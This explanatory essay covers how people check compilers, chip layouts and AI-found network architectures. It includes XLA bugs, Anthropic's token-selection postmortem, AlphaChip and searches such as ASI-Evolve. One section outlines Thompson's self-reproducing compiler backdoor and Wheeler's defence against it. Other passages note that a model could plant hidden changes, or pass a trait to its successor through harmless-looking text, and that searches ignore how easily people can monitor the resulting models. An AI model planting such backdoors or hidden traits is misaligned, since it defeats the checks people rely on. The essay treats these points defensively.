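TensorRight calculates how many axes it must check to prove that a rule holds for any number of axes. It proved 115 of 175 rules from XLA's simplifier, but it can't express operations that depend on how a tensor is laid out in memory, such as reshaping. Without such a tool, XLA's developers had relied on tests and kept some rules narrow. In a code comment, they wrote that they "cowardly refuse to think about" one harder case. TensorRight proved a version of the rule that covers it.

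Later passes, which turn tensor programs into chip instructions, have more errors. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has fixed more than 142 bugs in XLA's TPU version, with 103 more findings under review. Most gave wrong numbers without an error message. The compiler already had nearly 200,000 test cases, but these cover few of the possible combinations of operations and tile sizes. Some faults only slow or destabilise a long training run, which costs too much to repeat as a routine test.

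In one case, a program rounded numbers to 16 bits, converted them back to 32 bits and subtracted them from the originals to get the rounding errors. The XLA compiler skipped the rounding because, by default, it may keep more precision than the program requests. So the program computed x − x and returned zero for all 131,072 numbers. When engineers split the operation into parts to inspect it, the computer stored the intermediate result in 16 bits and the fault disappeared.

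Google also compares outputs whenever its software tries different tile sizes to find a faster one. A fault in a size that nobody uses yet can matter later, as it could for AlphaEvolve's tiling rule. These comparisons flagged one such fault, but engineers hadn't fixed it when a compiler update brought the faulty size into use a few days later, and a customer's evaluation scores fell by a factor of 100.

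AI agents now do some of this work. They read XLA's passes, write programs intended to break them and draft small corrections. Other agents review the drafts, and a human maintainer must approve each change. The agents found and fixed one bug in which writing to position 5 of a list also overwrote position 261. The compiler had numbered the positions with 8 bits, which can hold only 256 different values, so 261 became 5. Cano and colleagues had to steer the agents away from crashes, which are easy to find, and towards silent errors. They report that models rarely make small indexing mistakes in compiler code but often break unwritten assumptions known only to a maintainer. An equivalence checker can catch some of these errors without being given the assumption. Volta, the checker for GPU kernels, accepts kernels optimized by compilers as well as those written by people or models.

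An agent can also help build a compiler together with its proof. Cano and colleagues cite Axon, a verified compiler that Rinard (2026) developed with Lean and the coding agent Claude Code.

### The fault in Claude's token selection

A compiler fault affected users of Anthropic's model Claude in August 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces it to the step that chooses the next token. Claude calculates a probability for every token, selects tokens from the most likely down until their probabilities add up to, for example, 0.99, and picks one at random.

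Engineers at Anthropic had noticed in December 2024 that the most likely token sometimes vanished on TPUs. Claude computed the probabilities in 16 bits, but XLA carried out some operations in 32 bits, so two steps could identify different tokens as the most likely. As a simplified example, suppose one step computes the highest probability as 0.3010, while another rounds the same token's probability to 0.3008. If the program keeps only tokens whose probability reaches the maximum, it discards the most likely one. The engineers added a workaround and later learned that XLA was behaving as intended, under the same default that erased the rounding errors in Google's example.

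On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed new code that fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround. Removing the workaround exposed a separate bug in XLA. To save time, Anthropic had been using an approximate method to find the k most likely tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely of them. For some batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong tokens.

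Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and trials on small groups of users. Its evaluations did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token and partly because the scores were noisy. If a fault spoils one answer in 100, a score on 1,000 questions drops by at most about one point, less than the standard error of 1.6 points in the earlier example. Two unrelated faults in the same weeks made the problem harder to diagnose. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and the other put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

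Complaints from users led to the investigation. Engineers first saw the token-selection fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and restored the old code there on September 4. When reports about Opus 3 fit the same pattern, they restored it for that model too, on September 12. The fault was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on the surrounding operations and even on the use of debugging tools. They eventually isolated a short program that gave the right answer on ordinary processors and the wrong one on TPUs, and sent it to XLA's developers. Csmith uses the same kind of comparison, and here a single mismatch was enough to show an error that benchmark scores had not revealed. Anthropic also switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, which is slightly slower.

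### Thompson's hidden change

These were all accidents. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how a deliberate change to a compiler could carry over into every later version.

He first gave a harmless example. In C, \v stands for a character called the vertical tab, whose code number is 11. To add \v to a compiler, a programmer writes the number 11 in the compiler's source code and compiles it. The resulting compiler translates \v to 11, so the programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler still builds it into the next.

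An attacker can use the same method:

1. Add code to the compiler that recognises Unix's login program and makes it accept a secret password.
2. Add code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the result.
3. Compile and install this compiler, then restore the original source.

The source is clean, so reading it doesn't reveal the corruption, and compiling it with the installed compiler produces another corrupted compiler. Csmith would almost certainly miss the change because it affects only two particular programs. A proof like CompCert's would not exclude it either. The proof concerns CompCert's source, and Leroy lists the software that turns this source into a running program among the things users still have to trust.

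### Wheeler's reply

In his 2009 dissertation *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, David A. Wheeler showed how to detect such a change with the help of a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code and T the second compiler. Write A(s) for the program that A produces from s, and assume that A reproduces itself exactly, so that A(s) = A. The test has three steps:

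1. Compile s with T to get B = T(s).
2. Compile s again with B to get B(s).
3. Compare B(s) with A, bit by bit.

B and A normally consist of different instructions, because different compilers produced them. But if both are faithful translations of s, they must produce the same output from the same input, so B(s) is identical to A. If A contains Thompson's change and T doesn't, B(s) lacks the change and doesn't match A. Wheeler used the method on GCC, with an Intel compiler as T, and also showed that it detects a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

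T can be slow and have bugs, and may even contain hidden changes of its own, as long as it translates s correctly and doesn't insert the same change. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, which offers some reassurance about accidents but is no evidence against an attacker who corrupts both. AI agents could make second compilers much easier to write, but a model that wrote both A and T could have put the same hidden change in each.

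The builds must also be repeatable, so that the same source and settings always give the same bits. If a compiler stores the time of compilation in its output, the comparison fails even without tampering. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so people still have to read the source to check it for malicious code. If an AI agent wrote that source, running the agent again would probably give a different program, so a bit-by-bit comparison couldn't check the agent's work.

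Retraining a model with a new seed gives different parameters even if nothing is wrong. Developers could try to keep the seed, data order and every rounding step the same so that a second run gives identical bits. A match would confirm that the recorded code and corpus produced the model. But the corpus, unlike a compiler's source code, doesn't specify what the result should do, and a model can pass a trait to its successor through text that looks harmless.

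## Machine-made chip placements

Engineers can't rearrange a chip after manufacture, so they check its layout beforehand. Since 2020, Google has used its AlphaChip system, which learns to position the parts of a circuit, for some of the layouts in its TPUs. Researchers still disagree about whether AlphaChip beats older methods, but software can check whether a particular layout is valid, regardless of what produced it.

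### The placement problem

Chip designers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. A block can contain a few hundred macros (large components such as memories) and millions of standard cells (small logic gates). The netlist records which components must be wired together, but not where they go. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), which made AlphaChip's method widely known, estimates that 1,000 groups of components can be arranged on 1,000 grid cells in more than 10^2500 ways.

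AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning to place macros on a grid one at a time, starting with the largest. At each step, it excludes positions where macros would overlap or a grid cell would become too full. It can calculate a score only after it has placed the last macro and a simple method has positioned the standard cells in clusters. Once the search is over, commercial software places the individual cells and draws the wires.

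### Whether a layout is legal

Suppose one macro extends from 0 to 4 horizontally and from 0 to 3 vertically, and another extends from 3 to 6 horizontally and from 2 to 5 vertically. The ranges overlap in both directions, so the macros collide in a square one unit wide. Moving the second macro one unit to the right removes the collision. Ariane, an open-source processor that researchers often use as a test case, has 133 macros. That makes 8,778 pairs of macros, which a computer can check almost instantly.

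Engineers also check the finished layout against the manufacturer's design rules, which set limits such as the smallest allowed gap between two wires. A separate program reconstructs the circuit from the drawn shapes and compares it with the netlist. This comparison can reveal a missing connection even if every wire meets the design rules.

Signals must also arrive on time. If the clock allows 1,300 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), a signal that takes 1,390 is 90 picoseconds late. Engineers report how late the latest signal is and the total lateness of all late signals. Slowing the clock from 769 to 719 million ticks per second would give this signal enough time, so the same layout can fail at one clock speed and pass at another. Once the designers fix the speed, the check has a definite answer, although its trusted base includes a model of how fast the manufactured gates and wires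 will be.

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised late 2025) compared AlphaChip with other methods on three designs in three manufacturing technologies. The finished layouts passed the design-rule check, except for those of one design in one technology, where every method's layout had spacing errors because a few macro pins lay under a layer that blocks wiring. All the layouts in the main comparison, including those by human experts, missed their clock targets and would have needed a slower clock or more work.

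### Whether two circuits are equivalent

Moving a macro doesn't change what a circuit computes, but the software that completes the layout edits the circuit. It can enlarge gates, add amplifiers to long wires and rearrange logic to shorten slow paths. In one design that Cheng and colleagues tested, the total area of the standard cells varied by about 4% depending on where the macros were. Engineers therefore need to confirm that the edited circuit still computes the same function.

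Suppose a circuit has three inputs, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1, and uses three gates to compute (a AND b) OR (a AND c). A replacement saves a gate by computing a AND (b OR c). A faulty replacement computes a AND (b XOR c), where XOR gives 1 only when its two inputs differ.

| a | b | c | Original | Replacement | Faulty replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
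| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first row covers four inputs, so the table covers all eight. The correct replacement always matches the original, while the faulty one fails only when all three inputs are 1. A single random test would miss that fault seven times out of eight.

Larger circuits have too many possible inputs to try them all. An equivalence checker gives both circuits the same inputs and combines their outputs with XOR, which gives 1 when they differ. Like Alive2, it then uses a solver to find an input that makes the result 1 or prove that none exists. The solver can often do this without listing every case. Here, both correct circuits give 0 when a is 0 and b OR c when a is 1. For circuits with memory, the checker usually compares the logic between corresponding storage elements one piece at a time.

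Such a proof could also have covered the TPU circuit that AlphaEvolve simplified. But it shows only that two versions of a circuit are equivalent, so if the first version multiplies incorrectly, the second does too.

### The score that AlphaChip optimizes

A legal layout can still waste power or require a slow clock. Commercial software can measure this, but Mirhoseini and colleagues write that it can take up to 72 hours per layout, and their method learns from tens of thousands of layouts. Evaluating even 10,000 of them one after another could take 82 years. AlphaChip therefore optimizes an approximate score that a computer can calculate quickly:

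score = −(wirelength + λ · congestion + γ · density).

Congestion measures how much of the wiring space the layout uses in its most crowded areas, and density measures how tightly it packs components. The 2021 paper set both weights, λ and γ, to 0.01. Cheng and colleagues set both to 0.5, taking the congestion weight from the public code and basing the density weight on advice from Google's engineers.

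The wirelength of a net is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains all its pins. For pins at (0,0), (3,1) and (2,4), the horizontal positions run from 0 to 3 and the vertical ones from 0 to 4, so the wirelength is

(3 − 0) + (4 − 0) = 7.

Moving the third pin to (2,2) reduces the width plus height of the box around the pins from 7 to 3 + 2 = 5. The formula in the 2021 paper adds 1 to both the width and the height, which gives 9 and 7, so the difference is still 2.

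For three pins, the half-perimeter formula gives the length of the shortest wiring that uses only horizontal and vertical segments. For more pins, it can underestimate that length. Connecting the four corners of a unit square takes a length of 3, but the formula gives 2. The 2021 paper corrects for this by giving nets with more pins a larger weight. Real wires may also have to detour around crowded areas, which is one reason to include congestion.

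Long wires use more energy and delay signals, so wirelength is a reasonable stand-in for power and speed. The block's area is fixed before placement, and the density and congestion terms penalize layouts whose cells and wires wouldn't fit. But the score treats a long wire whose signal has time to spare the same as one that limits the speed of the whole chip.

Cheng and colleagues measured how well the score predicts the final results, using 30 good AlphaChip layouts of Ariane. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.40 for the length of the finished wires and 0.32 for power, but only 0.05 for the worst timing delay. Ignoring ties, the layout with the better score had the smaller worst delay in about 53% of pairs, when chance alone would give 50%. Restricting the sample to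 good layouts probably lowered these correlations, because such layouts differ less. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean objected to the same restriction in an earlier version of the study. They also replied that approximate training goals are often only weakly correlated with the real goal.

The score can also rank a much worse layout above a better one. For a processor called BlackParrot in an older 45-nanometre technology, AlphaChip's layout scored much better than a human expert's. But after the commercial software had finished both layouts, the human's needed 22% less wire, used less power and had less than a quarter of the total timing delay.

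### The dispute over the 2021 paper

Mirhoseini and colleagues trained AlphaChip on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, then gave it up to six hours on each of five new blocks. They concluded that its layouts were as good as or better than those of Google's human designers on all key measures. The results on individual blocks were mixed. AlphaChip reduced the worst delay on one block from 136 to 84 picoseconds, but on another it increased the total delay from 98 to 170 nanoseconds while using less power and wire. The researchers also judged three of the five layouts from RePlAce, an academic placement program, unusable because of timing or congestion.

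Google published code in 2022 but kept the TPU blocks secret. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt missing parts of the method and reported in 2023 that both commercial software and simulated annealing outperformed it. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, repeatedly moves or swaps components. It keeps changes that improve the score and, early in the search, some that worsen it, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a layout that no small change would improve.

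Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, combined this study with an unpublished one from inside Google and concluded that the 2021 paper had not improved on existing methods. He argued that the 2021 paper used too few blocks (five, all secret) for such noisy measurements, compared AlphaChip with a weak form of simulated annealing, and left out a step that used component positions from commercial software. He also alleged cherry-picking and misreporting in the paper.

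Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and point out that Markov had co-written the unpublished study and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Their technical objections concern the 2023 replication:

- It skipped pretraining, so AlphaChip had never seen another chip. In their own test on Ariane, an untrained version needed 48 hours to approach what a pretrained one achieved in six.
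- It used 26 processes to collect experience, compared with 512 in the original, and half as many GPUs.
- It stopped some training runs while they were still improving.
- It used 45- and 12-nanometre technologies, although Google designed its blocks for technologies below 7 nanometres.

*Nature* attached a warning to the 2021 paper in September 2023 and investigated. In September 2024, it removed the warning and published an addendum by the paper's authors. Goldie and colleagues quote one of the journal's editors as writing that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov replied that the addendum addressed none of his major concerns. The addendum reported results for one more secret block, and Google released the pretrained model without its training data, so outsiders could not rule out that the data had included a test circuit.

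### The 2025 tests

Cheng and colleagues responded with new experiments, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They used Google's pretrained model, 256 data-collection processes, twice the recommended number of training rounds and two 7-nanometre technologies. They kept eight GPUs because Google researchers had recommended that setup.

On Google's own public version of Ariane, where lower costs are better, AlphaChip's layout cost

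0.092 + 0.5 × 0.509 + 0.5 × 0.829 = 0.761,

while simulated annealing reached 0.750 in a fifth of the time. A commercial program from Cadence did worse on this formula, at 0.946, but it had the shortest estimated wires of all. Across the nine main test cases, simulated annealing beat AlphaChip on the formula in six and on the length of the finished wires in seven. AlphaChip had the smaller total delay in six cases according to the paper's text, or five according to its table.

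The timing comparison is weak evidence either way. When Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on one design, the total delay ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Three of those runs used the same seed and still gave 134, 60 and 124 nanoseconds. The difference in computing time is much clearer. One BlackParrot layout took about 21,500 processor-hours with AlphaChip, counting each GPU as ten processors, compared with 896 for simulated annealing and fewer than three for the Cadence program.

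The new tests support parts of Google's reply. Pretraining improved the score on most designs, and on a version of Ariane with 532 macros, the model succeeded only with pretraining. The omitted step of using the commercial positions also seems unimportant. Those positions shortened wires by up to 10% in the 2023 study, but the newer version of AlphaChip did about as well without them.

On public designs, the evidence now favours the older methods, but Google's designs may differ. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind comparison from 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. AlphaChip may do well on TPU blocks because it was trained on similar ones, but outsiders can't test this without the blocks.

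Engineers could tell whether a given layout was valid without settling any of this. Markov himself writes that AlphaChip and simulated annealing both find valid solutions early and gradually improve them. In their tests, Cheng and colleagues applied the same design-rule and timing checks to every layout, whether a person or a program had placed the macros.

Researchers are still working out what the score should measure. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists power delivery and electrical characteristics among the things wirelength leaves out, and favours learning the score from human experts' layouts.

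### Use in Google's chips

Goldie and colleagues report that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the layouts had shorter wires than layouts by Google's own designers, by a growing margin. According to Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*, AlphaChip also contributed to Ironwood, the generation after Trillium. Markov suggests that a company may use its own tool on unimportant blocks even if the tool is inferior. Goldie and colleagues reply that Google wouldn't weaken a multibillion-dollar project to support a research paper, and that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts. Google's use of the layouts in its products shows that they met its requirements, but not that another method would have done worse.

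Google trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). A valid but mediocre placement would make training and running them slower or more expensive without changing the results of the chip's arithmetic. An error in the timing model could be more serious, because a signal that arrived late on some chips could corrupt a calculation. Engineers test chips after manufacture, partly to catch faults that checking the design can't reveal.

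## Network architectures found by AI agents

Software can check a chip layout before anyone manufactures the chip, but nobody can tell from a network's design alone how well it will predict text. AI agents now propose network designs, write the code and train the networks. They can check a few properties of a design directly, and they choose among the designs that pass by testing how well the trained networks perform.

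### The ASI-Evolve loop

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for architectures, learning algorithms and ways of cleaning training text. Its architecture search looked for better forms of linear attention. Attention in a standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the attention computation. Linear attention instead updates a fixed-size summary at each token, so the computation only doubles.

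The search started from DeltaNet, a human design whose memory links keys to values. Suppose the memory returns 3 for some key and the new value is 5. When DeltaNet writes at full strength, it adds only the difference of 2, so the memory then returns 5. Adding the whole new value would make the memory return 8.

Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Learn: the system picks some earlier designs and retrieves related notes from a store of about 150, drawn from 100 research papers.
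2. Design: a language model writes the code for a new attention layer and explains the idea behind it.
3. Experiment: the system trains a network with the new layer and tests it.
4. Analyse: a language model reads the logs and scores and writes a report for later rounds.

An earlier paper, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes this search in more detail under the name ASI-Arch. The system keeps the 50 best designs so far. For each new design, it starts from one of the top ten and shows the language model four of the others as examples.

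FusionGatedFIRNet, the design that eventually scored highest, combines DeltaNet's memory with paths that process only nearby text. Some other designs use softmax to divide a fixed total weight among such paths, so one path can gain weight only if others lose it. Two paths might have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for example. FusionGatedFIRNet gives each path its own gate, a number between 0 and 1, so the weights could be 0.9 and 0.8. It also learns how long each attention head should retain information in memory.

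### Checks before training

An agent checks each design's code before training. Computation must grow more slowly than the square of the text's length, the layer must process text in chunks so that a GPU can work on many tokens at once, and the network must not be able to see future tokens. Another check rejects designs that merely repeat earlier ideas. If the code crashes, a debugging agent tries to repair it.

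Future words can leak into a network's predictions because, during training, it receives a whole passage and predicts every next word at once. In "The cat sat on the mat", it should predict "mat" from the five words before it, but "mat" is already in the GPU's memory. If an indexing mistake lets the network see one position too far, it can copy the answer. A sound network that gives the right word a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, on that word. The leaking network gives it a probability close to 1, so its loss is close to 0. The problem becomes apparent only when the network has to generate text, because there is then no next word to copy.

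A smaller leak is harder to spot. ASI-Arch discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's. DeltaNet's loss at the smallest size was 4.57, so the cut-off there is about 4.12. A design whose leak lowered its loss to 5% below DeltaNet's would pass this check and look like a very good result, since the best of the 105 successful designs was 6% below DeltaNet.

Changing later tokens and looking for any change before them can reveal a leak whatever the loss is. Take a layer that subtracts the average of the whole sequence from each number:

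- The input 2, 4, 9 has an average of 5 and gives −3, −1, 4.
- The input 2, 4, 3 has an average of 3 and gives −1, 1, 0.

Only the last input changed, but the first two outputs changed as well, so the layer leaks. A layer that subtracts the average of the numbers so far gives 0, 1, 4 before the change and 0, 1, 0 after it, so its first two outputs stay the same.

One such change larger than rounding error proves that a design leaks, but passing the test is weaker evidence that it doesn't. If a network processes tokens in chunks of 64, a test that changes only tokens in the next chunk will miss a leak within a chunk. ASI-Arch ran this test only on designs that reached the second stage. In the first stage it relied on the code review and the limit on loss, so a leaking design could have served as the starting point for others.

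### Scores at three sizes

The first stage trained networks of 20 million parameters on a billion tokens. Xu and colleagues scored each design as

(loss score + benchmark score + judge score) / 3.

The first two scores convert the improvement over DeltaNet to a scale from 0 to 1, on which each further gain counts for less. The third comes from a judge model, which rates the design's complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty from 1 to 10. On the judge's scale, DeltaNet is a 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, is a 10. Raising the judge's rating from 5 to 8 adds (3/9)/3, or 0.11, to the total.

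After about 900 rounds, better losses and benchmark results barely raised the first two scores, so the judge's score had more influence. Xu and colleagues intended this shift to encourage variety. It also made the later search increasingly favour designs that a language model rated highly.

About 150 designs went on to a second stage with 340 million parameters, and five of those to a third with 1.3 billion. The table shows FusionGatedFIRNet's average score on the same seven benchmarks at all three stages.

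| Parameters | DeltaNet | FusionGatedFIRNet | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 36.23 | 39.37 | 3.14 |
| 340 million | 41.16 | 44.02 | 2.86 |
| 1.3 billion | 57.23 | 58.67 | 1.44 |

The lead shrank at each step up in network size. Part of the early lead may have been luck, or the design may help large networks less than small ones. A single run at each size isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

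### One search in two papers

The search in Xu and colleagues' ASI-Evolve paper ran for 1,773 rounds, and 105 of the resulting designs beat DeltaNet at 340 million parameters. At 1.3 billion, FusionGatedFIRNet averaged 52.01 across 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet. The paper describes this 0.97-point lead as nearly three times Mamba2's lead over DeltaNet, and Mamba2 is a strong human design.

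The ASI-Arch paper reports the same number of rounds, the same 105 designs and the same benchmark scores as the ASI-Evolve paper, so the ASI-Evolve result is not an independent replication. The papers differ on other points. The ASI-Evolve paper gives 1,350 as the number of designs generated, while the ASI-Arch paper gives it as the number that beat DeltaNet in the first stage. The ASI-Evolve paper reports that the largest models trained on 100 billion tokens, while the ASI-Arch paper reports 15 billion. The lower figure is probably right, because the ASI-Arch paper lists 30,000 training steps, each with 256 passages of 2,048 tokens, for a total of 15.7 billion tokens. The higher figure may come from the name of the dataset, a 100-billion-token sample.

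Neither paper reports retraining a finalist with another seed. The ASI-Evolve paper repeats its search only on a puzzle about packing circles into a square. Xu and colleagues' ASI-Arch paper includes two shorter reruns of the architecture search, whose best designs scored 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3 (the sum of the three scores above). The search therefore seems to find high-scoring designs reliably, but the reruns don't test whether any particular design would keep its lead if retrained.

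The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the eight benchmarks used during the search, but by only 0.29 on six new ones. One finalist, AdaMultiPathGateNet, scored just below DeltaNet on the first group, with 55.74 against 55.76. FusionGatedFIRNet led DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the first group and 0.25 on the second.

Differences of this size can easily arise by chance. Gated DeltaNet counts as much better than DeltaNet on the judge's scale, yet it averaged 0.58 points lower and scored 6.6 points lower on one benchmark of yes-or-no questions. One reading test apparently has only 120 questions, since all its scores are multiples of 1/120, so a single answer is worth 0.83 points.

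The training losses are better evidence, because each averages over about half a million predictions. At 340 million parameters, all 105 designs had a lower loss than either DeltaNet or Gated DeltaNet, so they probably learn somewhat more from the same text. However, the ASI-Arch paper gives two different losses for the DeltaNet baseline at 20 million parameters, 4.57 in one table and 4.39 in a later comparison with nominally the same settings. The difference is about as large as the typical design's lead.

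The new designs also took more time and memory to train. At 1.3 billion parameters, the finalists processed between 3,426 and 4,168 tokens per second, compared with 5,063 for DeltaNet, and used 42% to 99% more memory. The comparison gave every model the same amount of text, but DeltaNet could have processed 21% to 48% more than the finalists in the same time. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore have done as well by training DeltaNet on more text.

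### Selection among noisy scores

Suppose 1,350 designs are equally good and their scores differ only by random noise. A single design has about one chance in 2,000 of scoring at least 3.3 standard deviations above the average. With 1,350 designs, the chance that at least one does is close to a half, and the best score will on average be about 3.3 standard deviations too high.

For ASI-Arch's first stage, the noise from the choice of questions can be estimated. The seven benchmarks in the table had 500 questions each at that stage, and a typical score was 36%, so the standard error is

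√(0.36 × 0.64 / 3,500) ≈ 0.8 points.

The best of 1,350 equally good designs would then appear to lead the average by 3.3 × 0.8, or about 2.6 points. FusionGatedFIRNet led DeltaNet by 3.14 points at this size. The estimate is rough because all designs answered the same questions, which reduces the noise in a comparison, while random seeds add to it. The search also used the loss and the judge's rating.

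Testing the chosen design again reduces the bias, because its luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second. If all the designs were equally good, the winner's lead would on average disappear. If they really differ, part of the lead survives. Write s for the standard deviation of the designs' true quality and n for that of the noise. With normally distributed quality and noise, the share of a lead that survives on average is

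s² / (s² + n²).

If s and n are equal, a lead of 3 points falls to 1.5.

In ASI-Arch's own scores, the ranking of the 105 designs changed a lot with model size. HyenaMAFR scored highest at 20 million parameters, with 40.69, but more than 60 of the others beat it at 340 million. The best at 340 million, OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter, had scored less than a point above DeltaNet at 20 million.

Picking a winner from the second test creates a new, smaller bias. The top score among 150 equally good designs is about 2.6 standard deviations too high, and the top score among five is about 1.2 too high. To remove this bias, researchers would have to retrain the winner after choosing it. The benchmarks should also be new, because a design that happens to suit particular questions keeps that advantage every time it is retested on them. The small lead on the six new benchmarks is therefore more informative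 than the larger lead on the eight familiar ones.

A later search had an even larger drop from its search score to its final test score. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 GPT-6 Astra agents different scientific backgrounds, such as control of dynamical systems or the design of computer memory. The agents tested 63 designs at 150 million parameters. Unlike ASI-Arch, this search gave every design the same amount of computation, so designs that needed more computation per token trained on less text. The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a single running vector to the memory of Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent human design.

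In one of the tests, the network has to retrieve a fact hidden in a long filler text. During the search, the winner scored 50.00 on such tasks and the human design scored 28.91. In the full test, the scores were 29.76 and 25.79, so the lead fell from about 21 points to about 4.

The main reason was probably the difference between the two tests rather than luck. The search test supplied the first token of the answer and corrected the network after each later token, so the search rewarded networks for continuing an answer even if they couldn't start one. In the full test, the network had to write the whole answer itself. On the simplest task with texts of about 4,000 tokens, Context-First DeltaNet got 98% right in the search test and 1% in the full test, while the human design got 25% and 19%.

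Liu and colleagues then trained both designs at 1.3 billion parameters. Context-First DeltaNet had the higher average score in every category, by 1.88 points on common-sense questions but only 0.43 on the hidden-fact tasks. They list a single training seed, so these leads have no measured margin of error either.

### Autoresearch and AIRA

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, uses a simpler loop. An agent makes one change to a training script and trains a small model for five minutes. If the loss on held-out text falls, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it undoes the change. Karpathy reported that the agent kept about 20 changes from roughly 700 trials, and that together they made a larger model train 11% faster.

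Some useless changes would survive this procedure by luck. If no change has any effect, the first trial beats the original with probability 1/2, the second beats both earlier scores with probability 1/3, and so on. Over 700 trials, the expected number of kept changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.

Twenty is well above that, and the larger model provided a fresh test, so the changes taken together probably helped, though not necessarily every one of them did. One of the changes reported as kept only replaced the random seed, which can produce a lucky run but can't improve the method. After a lucky run, the agent compares the next change with that result, so it may reject a small but real improvement.

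*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems. In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents spend 24 hours arranging known building blocks into networks with millions of parameters, and the best arrangements are the basis for larger models. This produced 14 architectures. At a billion parameters, two of them improved accuracy by 2.4% and 3.8% over Llama 3.2, a widely used open design. In AIRA-Design, 20 agents write new attention mechanisms and training scripts. On two tasks with long inputs, their designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human designs. One agent also beat the best published result on the autoresearch task. Pepe and colleagues call the work a step toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems.

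### Gains from architecture and gains from settings

An unrestricted agent may improve a model by changing its architecture or settings such as the learning rate. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) separates the two effects by running autoresearch in two versions, one in which the agent could change anything and one in which it could change only the settings. Wijaya ran each version three to five times, with about 100 five-minute trials per run.

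On English text, the original model needed 1.153 bits per byte (lower is better). An agent that could change only the settings reduced this to 1.147, and an agent that could change anything reduced it to 1.123. Wijaya attributes 81% of the improvement to architecture. On character strings that describe molecules, the restricted agent did better, with 0.581 against 0.586. The standard architecture may already suit these short strings, so the unrestricted agent spent trials on changes that didn't help. On proteins, the differences were too small to support a conclusion.

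These percentages depend on the five-minute test. Wijaya trained 20 architectures on the molecule data for five minutes and for two hours, and the rank correlation between the results was only 0.54. An architecture that learns quickly at first can do well in the short test and lose its lead later.

Wijaya also reports that all 41 architectural changes the agents discovered worked on the other kinds of data, with a loss of less than 1%. This standard is loose because the agent's total improvement on English was only 2.6%, and all versions were within 0.3% of one another on proteins. A change could therefore lose most of its benefit and still pass.

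In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) had agents design networks for 17 tasks, from classifying images to predicting fluid flow. The networks beat the best published results on 11 of the tasks. Control experiments on some tasks indicated that the gains came mainly from architecture. The main results come from one seed per task, but Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks with nine more seeds.

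Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments on recognising collisions in dashcam videos and found that architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores. But "architecture" includes the choice among six pretrained networks that turn video frames into numbers, and all of the top 100 experiments used the same one. Choosing that network was a good decision, but it didn't involve inventing a new design. Li also found that most of the improvement over the whole project came from fixing bugs in the experimental software.

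### Properties missing from the scores

The scores that guided ASI-Evolve, Liu and colleagues' agents and autoresearch didn't measure how easily people could monitor the finished model. For example, engineers may want to know which part of a text led to an answer. In a standard transformer, they can read how much weight each earlier token received, although this is imperfect evidence of its influence. Linear attention merges all earlier tokens into one memory, with no separate entry for each. FusionGatedFIRNet adds more paths, each with its own gate.

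These designs may be no harder to monitor in practice. Researchers could test this by planting a fact in a text, trying to locate it in the network's internal values, and comparing how often they succeed with different architectures. The judge model in ASI-Evolve rates a design's complexity, but simple code can still produce a network whose internal values are hard to interpret.

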